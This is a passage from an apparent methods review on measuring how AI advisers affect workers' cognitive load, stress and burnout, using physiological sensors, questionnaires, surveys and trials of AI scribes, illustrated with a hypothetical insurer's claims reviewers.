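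Students responded to the vibration 11.2% more slowly with AI. The difference was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the questions, when nobody had access to the AI. They scored almost the same either way (3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without), and their NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly. White and colleagues conclude that students did not notice how much effort using the AI took.

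To handle the typing problem, they dropped the 2.6% of responses from periods when students were typing to the chatbot. Keeping them would have raised the slowdown to 13.5%. However, students may also have been slower to press the button while they scrolled, copied code or moved between the two screens.

White and colleagues attribute the slower responses during the questions to a lingering effect of using the AI. Busy hands can't explain the delay, but another possibility is that some students still had more of the code to work out. About a quarter described letting the AI's explanations replace their own reading, and they may have had to go back to code they had only skimmed to answer the questions.

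Students filled in NASA-TLX after answering the questions, so they may have been rating the questions as much as the reading, which could help explain why the ratings didn't change. With only 20 students, the study could also have missed a modest change.

The evidence for the slowdown is good but weaker than its *p*-value of less than 0.001 suggests. The analysis covers 8,048 responses from 20 students and allows for some students being faster than others, but it assumes that AI slows everyone by the same percentage. If the effect varies between students, the estimate is much less certain than the number of responses implies, because there were only 20 students. The result is still worth taking seriously, since a questionnaire alone would not have revealed any drawback.

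### What the body's signals measure

Physiological signals need no extra task, although the equipment can be uncomfortable. All of them also change for reasons unrelated to load or stress.

| Signal | Recording | Usual score | Delay | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | An infrared camera films the eye | Diameter compared with just before the task | About a second | Room light, screen brightness, direction of gaze, drugs |
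| Heart rate variability | Chest electrodes or an optical sensor time each heartbeat | Variation in the time between beats | Usually needs one to five minutes of data | Breathing, speech, movement, posture, fitness, caffeine, time of day |
| Skin conductance | Electrodes on the fingers or palm pass a weak current | Average level, or brief rises per minute | One to four seconds | Temperature, movement, speech, deep breaths |
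| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages | Strength of rhythms at particular frequencies | Well under a second, but researchers often average over many seconds | Blinks, jaw movement, speech, drowsiness |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Sensors shine light through the forehead | Change in oxygen-carrying blood | About five seconds | Movement, hair, breathing, blood flow in the scalp |
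| Cortisol | The person gives saliva samples | Change in concentration since before the work | About 20 to 30 minutes | Time of day, waking, food, caffeine, exercise, contraceptive pills |

Each score needs a baseline because people differ greatly at rest. A fit person's heart may beat 50 times a minute and a colleague's 80, regardless of mental workload. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) therefore recommends using the change from rest rather than the raw heart rate.

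**Pupil size** is one of the better signals of mental effort when the lighting is constant. In *EEG, Pupil Dilations, and Other Physiological Measures of Working Memory Load*, people's pupils widened steadily over four levels of a memory task. In *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response*, pupil size distinguished the easiest problems from the hardest as well as NASA-TLX did, but blink rate did not distinguish them.

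Light is the main difficulty in measuring mental effort from pupil size, because it can change the pupil's diameter by several millimetres, while mental effort usually changes it by less than half a millimetre. If the AI's advice appears in a bright white window, the reviewer's pupils will shrink whether or not the claim has become easier to check. Excitement also widens the pupils, and they don't always keep widening as work gets harder. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty. Players also reported the most enjoyment and focus when their pupils were widest, so they may have been less involved when the game was too hard.

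**Heart rate variability** usually falls under effort or stress, as the heart beats more regularly. A common score, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between one interval and the next. If four successive intervals last 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −30 and 40, and

RMSSD = √((1,600 + 900 + 1,600) / 3) = 37 milliseconds.

A real recording would include hundreds of beats.

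Heart measures agree poorly with what people report. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* compared several of them with NASA-TLX workload ratings from 61 people in simulations of military medical care. All the correlations were between -0.22 and 0.22. *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding* gives 0.10 to 0.30 as the usual range for such correlations, but its own were 0.64 to 0.79. It attributes the higher figures mainly to pooling measurements from three very different levels of crowding. Ratings and heart rhythm both changed with crowding, which made them correlate across the pooled data, but neither would necessarily predict the other within one classroom.

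**Skin conductance** rises when sweat glands become more active, which happens with almost any kind of arousal. A reviewer's conductance might rise because a claim is hard, a manager has walked in or the AI has said something funny. In *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting*, correlations between skin conductance and ratings of surgical workload ranged from −0.06 to 0.35, and none was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.35 would have been significant with 40 people, so the sample was probably smaller than that, and a moderate link remains possible.

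**EEG** measures of cognitive load usually combine two rhythms. Theta waves, at about 4 to 8 cycles a second, tend to strengthen over the front of the head when a task needs concentration. Alpha waves, at about 8 to 13 cycles a second, tend to weaken when people attend to what they see. EEG is more specific to mental work than sweat or heart rhythm, and fast enough to show the response to a single recommendation. But jaw and eye muscles produce much larger voltages than the brain, which is a serious problem if people talk to the AI.

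**fNIRS** measures blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, usually behind the forehead. Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood, so the signal tends to rise with demands on memory and planning. It is less sensitive than EEG to blinks and muscle activity. Because blood flow takes several seconds to respond, fNIRS is better for comparing whole claims than moments within a claim.

**Cortisol**, a hormone, tracks stress better than cognitive load. It rises most reliably when people feel that others are judging them and that they have little control, and solving a hard problem in private may not raise it. Because cortisol rises after a delay, a saliva sample cannot show which claim was stressful. Levels are also high after waking and fall during the day, so a reviewer who works alone in the morning and with the AI in the afternoon would seem less stressed with the AI even if the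 AI made no difference. Evaluators should compare samples from the same time of day.

### Measures that respond to the task but not to each other

If all these signals measured load, people who showed a large change on one should also show a large change on the others. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones, Barber and Abich (2015) tested this by having 150 people operate a simulated unmanned ground vehicle while wearing sensors for heart activity, EEG, forehead blood oxygen and blood flow to the brain. They also tracked the operators' eyes. The operators looked for threatening figures in a video, watched for changes to symbols on a map, or did both at once.

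Many of the measures changed with the task. Watching the map lowered heart rate variability and raised theta activity and blood oxygen compared with watching the video. Doing both tasks at once did not affect those three measures, but it shortened the time people's eyes rested on one spot. NASA-TLX workload ratings were higher for the map than for the video, and highest for both tasks together. Each physiological measure was consistent when the researchers repeated it under 12 conditions.

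Yet the measures from different sensors were mostly unrelated, and their correlations with NASA-TLX were hardly larger than chance would produce. In samples of 150 people, the correlation between two unrelated measures falls between about -0.16 and 0.16 95% of the time. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber (2014), in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, ran a factor analysis on data from the same experiment. They found several factors, each tied to a single kind of response, but no general workload factor. They advise caution in judging an individual's workload from such measures.

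Two measures can both respond to a harder task and still not correlate across people. For example, a batch of difficult claims might lower one reviewer's heart rate variability by 12 milliseconds and widen their pupils by 0.1 millimetres, while for a colleague the changes are 4 milliseconds and 0.3 millimetres. On average, both measures correctly show that the batch was harder. But heart rate variability suggests that the first reviewer was under more load, and pupil size suggests that the second was.

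The measures can also point to different tasks as the hardest. In a simulation of a nuclear power plant's control room, 81 people checked controls, watched gauges for changes and adjusted settings. Their ratings and the blood oxygen readings were highest for watching the gauges. EEG, under its usual interpretation, showed that watching the gauges was the least demanding task, while heart activity and blood flow to the brain pointed to checking controls as the hardest. An evaluator with only one sensor would not have seen these differences, and their conclusion would have depended on which sensor they used.

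Matthews and colleagues consider whether better measurement would make the measures agree more closely. Movement spoils recordings, many experiments are small, and people differ in which part of the body responds most. Correlations may be stronger when researchers track changes within one person instead of comparing different people. Matthews and colleagues still doubt that perfect instruments would make the measures interchangeable, because felt effort, bodily responses and how a person divides their attention are different things.

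Physiological signals can still help predict errors on a particular task, even though they can't serve as a general measure of load. In the vehicle study, questionnaires and physiological measures together accounted for about 40% of the variation in how accurately people noticed changes on the map, eight percentage points more than the questionnaires alone.

### Wearables and trained detectors

Many recent systems use machine learning to combine several signals into one estimate of load or stress. Developers record people in easy and hard conditions, label each stretch of data with its condition and train a model to predict the label. In *REVELIO* (2025), for example, the labels come from the difficulty the researchers set for each task, so the models estimate the demands of the task, not the person's cognitive load. If an experienced reviewer found a "hard" claim easy, their data would still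 be labeled "high load" in training.

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on whose data developers use to test it. If they train it on the first part of each person's recording and test it on the rest, it can learn patterns specific to that person. Researchers who tuned models this way to each of 14 volunteers could tell a hard memory task from an easy one with just over 90% accuracy from two minutes of data. That accuracy came mostly from EEG, and adding the other sensors did not significantly improve it.

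An insurer that buys a stress detector needs to know how well it works on reviewers whose data the developers never had. Nkurikiyeyezu, Yokokubo and Lopez (2019) tested this for detectors that use physiological signals. A general model's accuracy on new people was only 42.5%, and it varied widely from person to person. Adding 100 samples from the new person to the training data raised accuracy to 95.2%. That figure may be too optimistic for everyday use, since samples from the same recording session tend to be similar, and a person's signals may differ a week later.

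Results for unseen people are sometimes better. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 people with chest and wrist sensors for WESAD, a dataset that many later studies use. Their best model separated stress from other states with 93% accuracy in people left out of training. Accuracy fell to 80% when it also had to separate amusement from a neutral state. The stress came from giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of an audience, which contrasts much more sharply with rest than ordinary claims work does.

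Wrist-worn devices usually measure the pulse by shining a light into the skin, and arm movements disturb the reading. Many consumer watches turn heart rate and its variability into a "stress" score using a formula that the manufacturer keeps secret. Siepe and colleagues (2025) compared scores from Garmin watches with self-reports that nearly 800 students in the Netherlands gave several times a day. The stress scores had almost no relation to reported stress, although the agreement on sleep was better.

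People's reports of stress are an imperfect standard, and a watch might detect strain that its wearer doesn't notice. But the watch's stress score can also rise because of exercise, illness or excitement. An evaluator who uses a wearable should obtain the raw heartbeat intervals, discard periods of movement and test the result against something other than the manufacturer's score. Developers of stress detectors should also report accuracy on new people, on new days and in real work, since success in one of these tests does not guarantee success in the others.

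### Recording the brain while people use AI

The best-known study of brain activity during AI use is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. They divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote short essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. They used EEG recordings to calculate how strongly activity at each electrode seemed to influence activity at the others. These connections were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

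Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had practised writing unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues suggested that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt", and many news stories reported that ChatGPT harms the brain.

The study does not show that. Weaker connections while ChatGPT is doing some of the writing may just mean that the person has less to do, which is often why people use it. The groups also spent their time differently, and copying and reading text involve different brain activity from composing it. The evidence for a lasting effect comes from the fourth session, which had only nine people in each group. In a comment, Stankovic and colleagues (2026) criticise the small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of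 the detail needed to reproduce them. The finding about quotations is easier to interpret than the EEG, and it required no sensors.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to find out what people had seen before the AI misled them. Seventeen participants watched a simulated drone flight in virtual reality and decided whether objects on the ground were targets. A coloured marker showed the AI's classification. The AI was fast but less accurate in some blocks, and slow but more accurate in others.

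When the AI was right, people were right 87% of the time with the fast version and 90% with the slow one. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy fell to 50% and 61%. A model that classified the objects from people's EEG was more accurate on these trials, at 70% and 76%. The researchers also simulated eight-person teams by combining participants' answers. Adding the EEG signals raised these teams' accuracy from 74% to 82% when the fast AI was wrong.

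People resisted the fast AI's wrong markers about half the time. Baker and colleagues call this response blind compliance, but someone who complied blindly would have got every one of those trials wrong. The fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment cannot show that speed caused the difference. The simulated teams produced more than 11 million decisions, but all of them came from the same 17 people. A working system would have to combine the EEG with people's answers without knowing when the AI was wrong.

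### Reading trust from the body

Baker and colleagues' EEG model classified targets and did not estimate how much people trusted the AI, although the paper's title refers to trust. Other researchers want to measure trust from physiological signals so that they don't have to interrupt people with questions. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for emergency teams that would estimate trust from EEG, heart activity and eye movements. It would then adjust the AI's explanations, for example by shortening them when a person seemed overloaded. The researchers have not yet tested the design.

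The main difficulty is that the system would infer load, stress and emotion from the signals and then infer trust from those. A reviewer's heart rate might rise because the AI's advice looks wrong, or because the claim involves a dead child. To show that a signal measures trust, researchers would have to vary how well the AI deserves trust while keeping the difficulty of the work the same. They would then need to test the model on people whose data it was not trained on, and check that the signal predicts both what they say about the AI and whether they follow its advice. Until someone does this, evaluators should measure trust by asking people about it.

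### What European law allows at work

The law may bar employers in the European Union from using these methods. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which include faces, voices, heartbeats and typing patterns. It doesn't cover inferring a worker's mood from the words in an email, though data protection law still applies. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

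The Act's introductory text lists emotions such as happiness, anger and shame, and distinguishes them from physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents is therefore allowed. In principle, an insurer could also use a system that detects only whether reviewers are tired, but would still have to comply with data protection and employment law.

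Measuring stress is more restricted. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the medical and safety exceptions narrowly and state that they do not cover general monitoring of stress at work. Under the guidelines, a system for detecting burnout or depression among staff, for example, remains banned. The guidelines do not bind courts, but a company that ignored them would be taking a considerable risk.

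Neither stress nor cognitive load appears in the Act's list of emotions. A detector of mental effort is harder to classify, but it would probably fall under the ban if it also reported frustration. A DRT that only averages response times uses no AI to infer emotions, so the ban does not apply. The Act also exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research. A university could therefore test a stress detector on volunteers, but an insurer could not rely on that exemption to monitor its reviewers during their normal work.

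## Questionnaires and workplace surveys on stress

Skin conductance and cortisol can rise for many reasons besides stress, so researchers who want to know how stressed people feel have to ask them. They also have to choose what period to ask about, because a questionnaire on the past month will hardly register one tense afternoon, and one on the present moment can miss exhaustion that has built up over months.

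| Questionnaire | Period | Items and answers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, short form | Right now | 6, from 1 to 4 | "I am tense" |
| Short Stress State Questionnaire | Just before and just after a task | 24, from 1 to 5 | "I felt confident about my abilities" |
| Perceived Stress Scale | The last month | 10, from 0 to 4 | How often the person "felt nervous and stressed" |
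| Burnout Assessment Tool, shortest form | Work in general | 4, from 1 to 5 | "At work, I feel mentally exhausted" |

### Stress during a task

The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI) includes 20 items on how anxious a person feels at the moment. Marteau and Bekker (1992), in *The development of a six-item short-form of the state scale*, cut these to six. Three describe anxiety and three describe its absence, such as "I am relaxed".

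The hypothetical reviewer has just finished a batch of claims and answers 2 for tense, 1 for upset and 2 for worried, then 3 for calm, 2 for relaxed and 3 for content. The evaluator reverses the last three by subtracting each from 5, which gives 2, 3 and 2. The six numbers add up to 12, and multiplying by 20/6 converts this to a score of 40 on the full version's range of 20 to 80.

In Marteau and Bekker's studies, the short form correlated at more than 0.90 with the full form. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the full form's 20 items include the six in the short form. A later analysis of 297 patients, *Measuring Patient Anxiety in Primary Care*, found that the six items measure a single thing.

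The score is coarse for any one person because a one-step change on one item moves it by 3.3 points. *Double-duty caregivers enduring COVID-19 pandemic to endemic* counted scores below 40 as minimal anxiety and scores of 41 or more as moderate or severe. A one-step change on each of two items can move a person from 36.7 to 43.3, and so from minimal to moderate or severe anxiety. Averages over many reviewers are therefore safer to use than individual scores.

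Anxiety is also only one part of stress. The Short Stress State Questionnaire (SSSQ) is a broader measure, which Helton built from a 90-item questionnaire that was too long for most experiments (*Validation of a Short Stress State Questionnaire*, 2004). Its three parts are engagement, which covers energy and motivation ("I was motivated to do the task"), distress, which covers bad moods ("irritated"), and worry, which covers thoughts about oneself and other people's opinions ("I felt concerned about the impression I'm making"). People answer before and after the task, and the evaluator subtracts the earlier score from the later one.

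In *The Short Stress State Questionnaire in German (SSSQ-G)*, Ringgold, Shields and colleagues (2024) tested the translated questionnaire on 213 people, mostly students. Some faced a mock job interview and then counted down from 2,043 in steps of 17, in front of two people in white coats who showed no emotion. The others did a fast colour-matching task in virtual reality, with rules that kept changing.

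| Change after the task | Interview and arithmetic (84 people) | Virtual reality task (129 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | Rose |
| Worry about others' opinions | Rose | No clear change |
| Confidence | Fell | No clear change |
| Motivation | No clear change | Rose |
| Reflection on oneself | No clear change | Fell |
| Total stress score | Rose | No clear change |

The total score counts higher motivation and less self-reflection as lower stress. In the virtual reality task, these changes cancelled out the rise in distress, so the total would have been misleading. Evaluators should therefore report engagement, distress and worry separately.

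Even three parts may be too few. A three-factor model fitted the German answers poorly, with a root mean square error of 0.117, above the 0.08 threshold that Ringgold and colleagues used. A six-factor model, which splits each part in two, fitted acceptably. But they added factors until the fit was good enough, so the number of factors has to be confirmed in a new sample. They also analysed changes in the answers, while the English validation analysed the answers themselves, which may explain some of the disagreement.

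Effect sizes on this questionnaire can look very large. Across both tasks, average distress rose from 1.3 to 1.9 on the five-point scale, a rise of 1.7 standard deviations based on the pre-task standard deviation of 0.35. The effect size is so large mainly because hardly anyone was distressed beforehand, so the initial scores varied little.

### High load without distress

The frustration item of NASA-TLX is partly about stress, and two of the other feelings it lists, irritation and annoyance, are also distress items on the SSSQ. If TLX scores and distress rise together, part of the link comes from this overlap. To study how load relates to stress, it is better to average the other five TLX items (which gives 47 instead of 45 for the invented reviewer's work without the AI) and report frustration next to the stress scores.

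People can score high on the other five items without distress, for example when they see a hard task as a challenge rather than a threat. Engagement and distress can also rise together, as in the virtual reality task, which made people more motivated and more irritated.

This matters for AI because an assistant that settles the easy claims leaves the reviewer with the hard ones, which would raise mental demand per claim. If engagement also rose and distress stayed the same, the reviewer may simply find the job more interesting.

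### Strain over weeks

People filling in the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS) rate how often in the last month they found their lives unpredictable, uncontrollable or overwhelming. Six of the ten items are negative and four are positive, such as how often they felt that things were going their way. The evaluator reverses the scores on the positive items and adds up all ten for a total from 0 to 40.

*Psychometric testing of the 10-item perceived stress scale for Chinese nurses* reports an alpha of 0.85 among 708 nurses. The positive and negative items formed two factors, as they did on the Jian trust scale, and the wording may again be partly responsible. When 182 people answered twice within three months, their scores correlated at 0.66. If the standard deviation between people was the same both times, the standard deviation of individual changes was √(2 × (1 − 0.66)) = 0.82 times as large.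 Large shifts are common even when nobody has introduced anything new, so a change in one reviewer's score means little.

The scale has no natural threshold for too much stress. *Perceived stress and coping among adults in Germany* defined elevated stress as a score at or above the 75th percentile. About a quarter of adults meet that definition in any year, however stressful the year was, so the cut-off is useful only for comparing groups.

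The one-month recall period is the main difficulty for evaluating AI. If an insurer's reviewers answer the questionnaire two weeks after an AI adviser is installed, half of the period they are asked about came before it. Their answers also reflect stress from outside work, such as illness, debts and children. Some researchers reword the items to refer to work, as in *Work-Related Stress of Polish School Principals during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, but they then need to recheck the reliability and factor structure.

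Burnout is narrower than stress because it comes from work. The World Health Organization describes it as exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a reduced sense of effectiveness, resulting from chronic workplace stress. The classic questionnaire is the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Researchers dissatisfied with it developed the Burnout Assessment Tool, which covers exhaustion, mental distance from work, and trouble controlling one's attention and emotions.

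The tool's shortest form has one item for each of these four symptoms, and the score is the average of the answers. If the reviewer answers 4 for exhaustion, 2 for lack of enthusiasm, 3 for trouble staying focused and 1 for losing control of emotions, the score is 2.5. According to *The Associations among Destructive Leadership, Job Demands and Resources, and Burnout*, this form correlates at 0.92 with the 23-item original and has an alpha of 0.73. The alpha is modest, but answers about four different symptoms should not agree perfectly. *The Hungarian adaptation of the work-related Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)* describes tests of the long form on representative samples of 1,500 Flemish and 1,500 Dutch people, which supported combining the symptoms into one score.

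*AI and the Rise of Cognitive Overload* (George Mason University, 2026) defines technostress as "the strain that occurs as those tools grow more complex". The best-known scale, which Ragu-Nathan, Tarafdar and colleagues published in 2008, covers more than complexity. People rate how far technology forces them to work faster, intrudes on their private life, is too hard to understand, threatens their job and keeps changing. In the original research, people with higher scores tended to have lower job satisfaction, which is some evidence that the scale is valid.

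Researchers usually adapt such scales to AI by replacing "technology" with "AI" in the items, but the reworded items may not cover the right problems. Most people can use a chatbot within minutes, so the items on complexity may miss the difficulty of checking its answers. The items also mostly cover causes of stress. A reviewer may agree that the software changes constantly and not mind, so an evaluator who wants to measure strain should add a burnout scale.

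### Two surveys of people who use AI

In March 2026, many news outlets reported that AI was giving workers "brain fry". The reports originated with *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) that describes a January 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the survey asked whether respondents had ever experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes.

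Because the question used the word "ever", the 14% includes people who had only one episode, which could have lasted a single afternoon. The figure therefore cannot show how many workers suffer from brain fry at any given time, or how badly. The question also required respondents who had been exhausted after a long day with AI to decide whether the AI was the cause, and it is doubtful that people can tell.

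ITPro reports that rates of "AI brain fry" differed by job, from 26% in marketing to about 9% among managers and leaders. Rates were also higher with certain kinds of use, especially juggling several tools or AI agents. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting a model's text, put in 14% more mental effort and reported 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. Self-rated productivity was higher among people using up to three AI tools but dropped among those using four or more.

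Among people with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. At most about 210 respondents can have reported brain fry, so the true gap could be from about 2 to 16 percentage points.

Bedard and colleagues distinguish brain fry from burnout, which is chronic. The distinction seems useful, because people who used AI for routine tasks reported less burnout but no less mental fatigue, according to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources. But the two may be hard to separate on a questionnaire, because people with brain fry described mental fog and difficulty focusing, and the Burnout Assessment Tool counts trouble staying focused as a symptom of burnout.

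The results of a larger survey, BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), seem more positive. It covered 11,749 employees in 14 markets. Among regular AI users, 67% said they enjoyed work more since adopting AI, and 41% said their cognitive load had increased. BCG calls this a "joy paradox", but the two findings conflict only if cognitive load is assumed to be unpleasant.

At least 67 + 41 − 100 = 8% of users must have reported both. The real overlap is probably much larger, because people who reported a higher load were more likely to enjoy their work, by 43 percentage points among those who had used AI for less than six months and by 21 among those who had used it for more than a year. This is good evidence that load and distress are separate. BCG labels the 41% "increased mental strain" on one of its slides, although the question was about cognitive load.

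The 14% and the 41% are compatible, because a person can find work more demanding than before without ever having been too tired to think. Other answers in the BCG survey suggest where the extra demand comes from, since 67% of all respondents said AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work, and 52% said they spent more time reviewing and correcting AI output.

BCG, a consulting firm, ran both surveys, though Bedard's team also included researchers from the University of California, Riverside. Both reports recommend that managers redesign work around AI, and BCG sells advice on how to do that. The percentages may still be right, but BCG's commercial interest is a reason to read the survey questions before relying on the headline results.

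### Cause, selection and change over time

Each survey questioned people once, so neither can establish what AI did to them. People who use a lot of AI differ from those who don't, and some of the differences affect stress. Suppose an insurer has 100 reviewers and AI has no effect on exhaustion at all. Those with heavy caseloads are more often exhausted, and they are also keener to try the AI:

| Invented case | Use AI | Of these, exhausted | Don't use AI | Of these, exhausted |
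|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy caseload | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Light caseload | 20 | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 17 (34%) | 50 | 9 (18%) |

In this example, AI users are almost twice as likely to be exhausted purely because of differences in caseload. Comparing people with similar caseloads removes the gap, but researchers running a real survey can adjust only for what they measured. Selection can also make AI look better than it is. People who found it exhausting may have stopped using it or left the company, and BCG's figures on enjoyment include only regular users.

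BCG claims that there is an AI "honeymoon", in which new users enjoy the extra load and later need a clear strategy from their leaders to stay happy. It compared new users with different people who had started more than a year earlier, and these early adopters may always have been a different kind of employee. A survey would need to question the same people repeatedly to show whether enjoyment fades.

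Asking people how they have changed "since adopting AI" doesn't solve this, because it relies on their memory of how work used to feel. The developers in METR's study could not accurately judge even how AI had affected the time their work took.

### Trials and before-and-after studies

Rogelberg describes a study led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that followed a US technology firm with 200 employees for eight months. It found that AI increased workloads, which led to more burnout. Eight months is long for this field, but in a single firm it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of other events.

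Most of the stronger evidence comes from health care, especially from studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to spend two months using one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or working as usual. The University of California, Los Angeles, was among the funders.

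| Change compared with usual work (95% range) | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Scores on the Mini-Z, a short questionnaire on burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50, also improved by nearly three points with either scribe. These gains are modest, though the physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. DAX users felt less burdened although they saved no detectable time, perhaps because the scribe made writing notes less tiring. But the physicians knew whether they had been given a scribe, and those who had hoped for one and did not get it may have rated their work more harshly. The researchers say the results on strain need confirmation.

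A second trial, by Afshar and colleagues, lasted 24 weeks. Its 66 practitioners received a scribe at different, randomly chosen times, and those still waiting served as the comparison. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (0.25 to 0.62).

Studies without a comparison group report larger effects. Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that burnout among clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. They point out that participants may have been enthusiastic about new technology, and that some may have answered to please their managers because the survey was not anonymous. People may also volunteer for such a pilot when they are most exhausted, and many would have recovered somewhat without the scribe.

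Some smaller studies found no significant change in burnout. In one, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), physicians still reported less work from writing notes. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* mentions another, at a cancer centre, where the average Mini-Z score rose from 33.3 to 35.9. The trial by Lukac and colleagues found nearly the same improvement, so the cancer centre study may have been too small for the change to be significant.

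Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies, 13 of them on scribes. They pooled three before-and-after studies and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, range 0.25 to 0.86). The range expected at a new hospital is far wider (0.06 to 3.82), as expected with only three studies, so burnout there could also rise.

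The review reports that scribes reduced load by 14 to 40 points out of 100, but the 40 appears to come from Lukac and colleagues' task-load scale, which runs to 400. That drop would be about 10 points out of 100. The review's pooled result for work exhaustion also includes a study in which GPT-4 helped with handling messages rather than acting as a scribe.

Other kinds of medical AI did less well. When a children's emergency department introduced an AI that warns of sepsis, staff's NASA-TLX scores rose from 43 to 57. Radiologists who used an AI to read prostate scans reported no lower load, and their reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. These studies measured load, and stress may have changed differently. Still, the insurer should not expect the scribes' results. A scribe takes over a chore that many doctors dislike, but an AI that advises on insurance claims is more like the sepsis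 warning system, which gives staff something more to check. The insurer could copy Afshar and colleagues' design, introducing the adviser to one team at a time in random order and giving every team the same burnout questionnaire each month.

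## Choosing a set of measures and reading conflicting results

An insurer can't use every available measure of its reviewers' performance, trust, cognitive load and stress, because the questionnaires and tests would take up much of the working day and change how people work. It has to choose a few based on what it needs to decide.

### From the decision to the measures

To decide whether to buy the AI adviser, the insurer mainly needs to compare accuracy and time per claim with and without it. To redesign an adviser it already has, it needs to locate the problems by breaking down errors by type of claim, computing RAIR and RSR, and looking at the individual NASA-TLX items. Training is worth paying for if reviewers follow the AI on the wrong claims but could learn to recognise its mistakes. The insurer should then measure how well they tell good advice from bad before the course, and again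 afterwards on new claims. Reasons to withdraw the adviser include errors caused by its advice, rising exhaustion among reviewers, and a decline in how well they work without it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts methods from medicine and other fields, recommends choosing a single main outcome that matches the decision and stating in advance how large a change would matter. The insurer might decide to buy the adviser if reviewers get at least five more claims in 100 right without taking longer or wrongly refusing more valid claims.

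Any further measure should be able to change the decision or help explain the main result. If the insurer would buy the adviser whatever reviewers' heart rates were, it has no reason to record them. Each measure also has to suit the people and the work. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025), which assesses questionnaires on these grounds among others, notes that one measure of team cohesion has questions that only make sense for teams in the same place. That measure would not suit reviewers who work from home.

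### Cost, disturbance and information

| Kind of measure | Cost | Disturbance | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and time | High if experts have to check the answers | Little or none | Whether the work improved |
| Logs of clicks, documents opened and changed answers | Low after the initial programming | None during the task, though staff may dislike monitoring | What people looked at before deciding |
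| First answer before the advice | A little time on every claim | May change how people use the advice | Which errors the AI corrected or caused |
| Short ratings | Seconds each | Slight | How trust or load changes over time |
| Long questionnaires | A minute or more each | Little at the end of a session, more in the middle | What people distrust or find demanding |
| Detection response task | Equipment and extra sessions | High | Loss of attention that people may not notice |
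| Physiological signals | Equipment, specialist analysis, lost data | Depends on the sensor | Changes from moment to moment, with many possible causes |
| Interviews | Many hours of analysis | None if held afterwards | Possible reasons for the results |

Logs often provide the most useful information for the effort. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of prewritten AI responses. One group saw how uncertain the AI was about each step of its reasoning. They agreed with the AI about as often as people who were shown no uncertainty (66.9% and 67.4%), but they clicked on its links for 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Without the logs, the only evidence that they checked less would have been their own reports.

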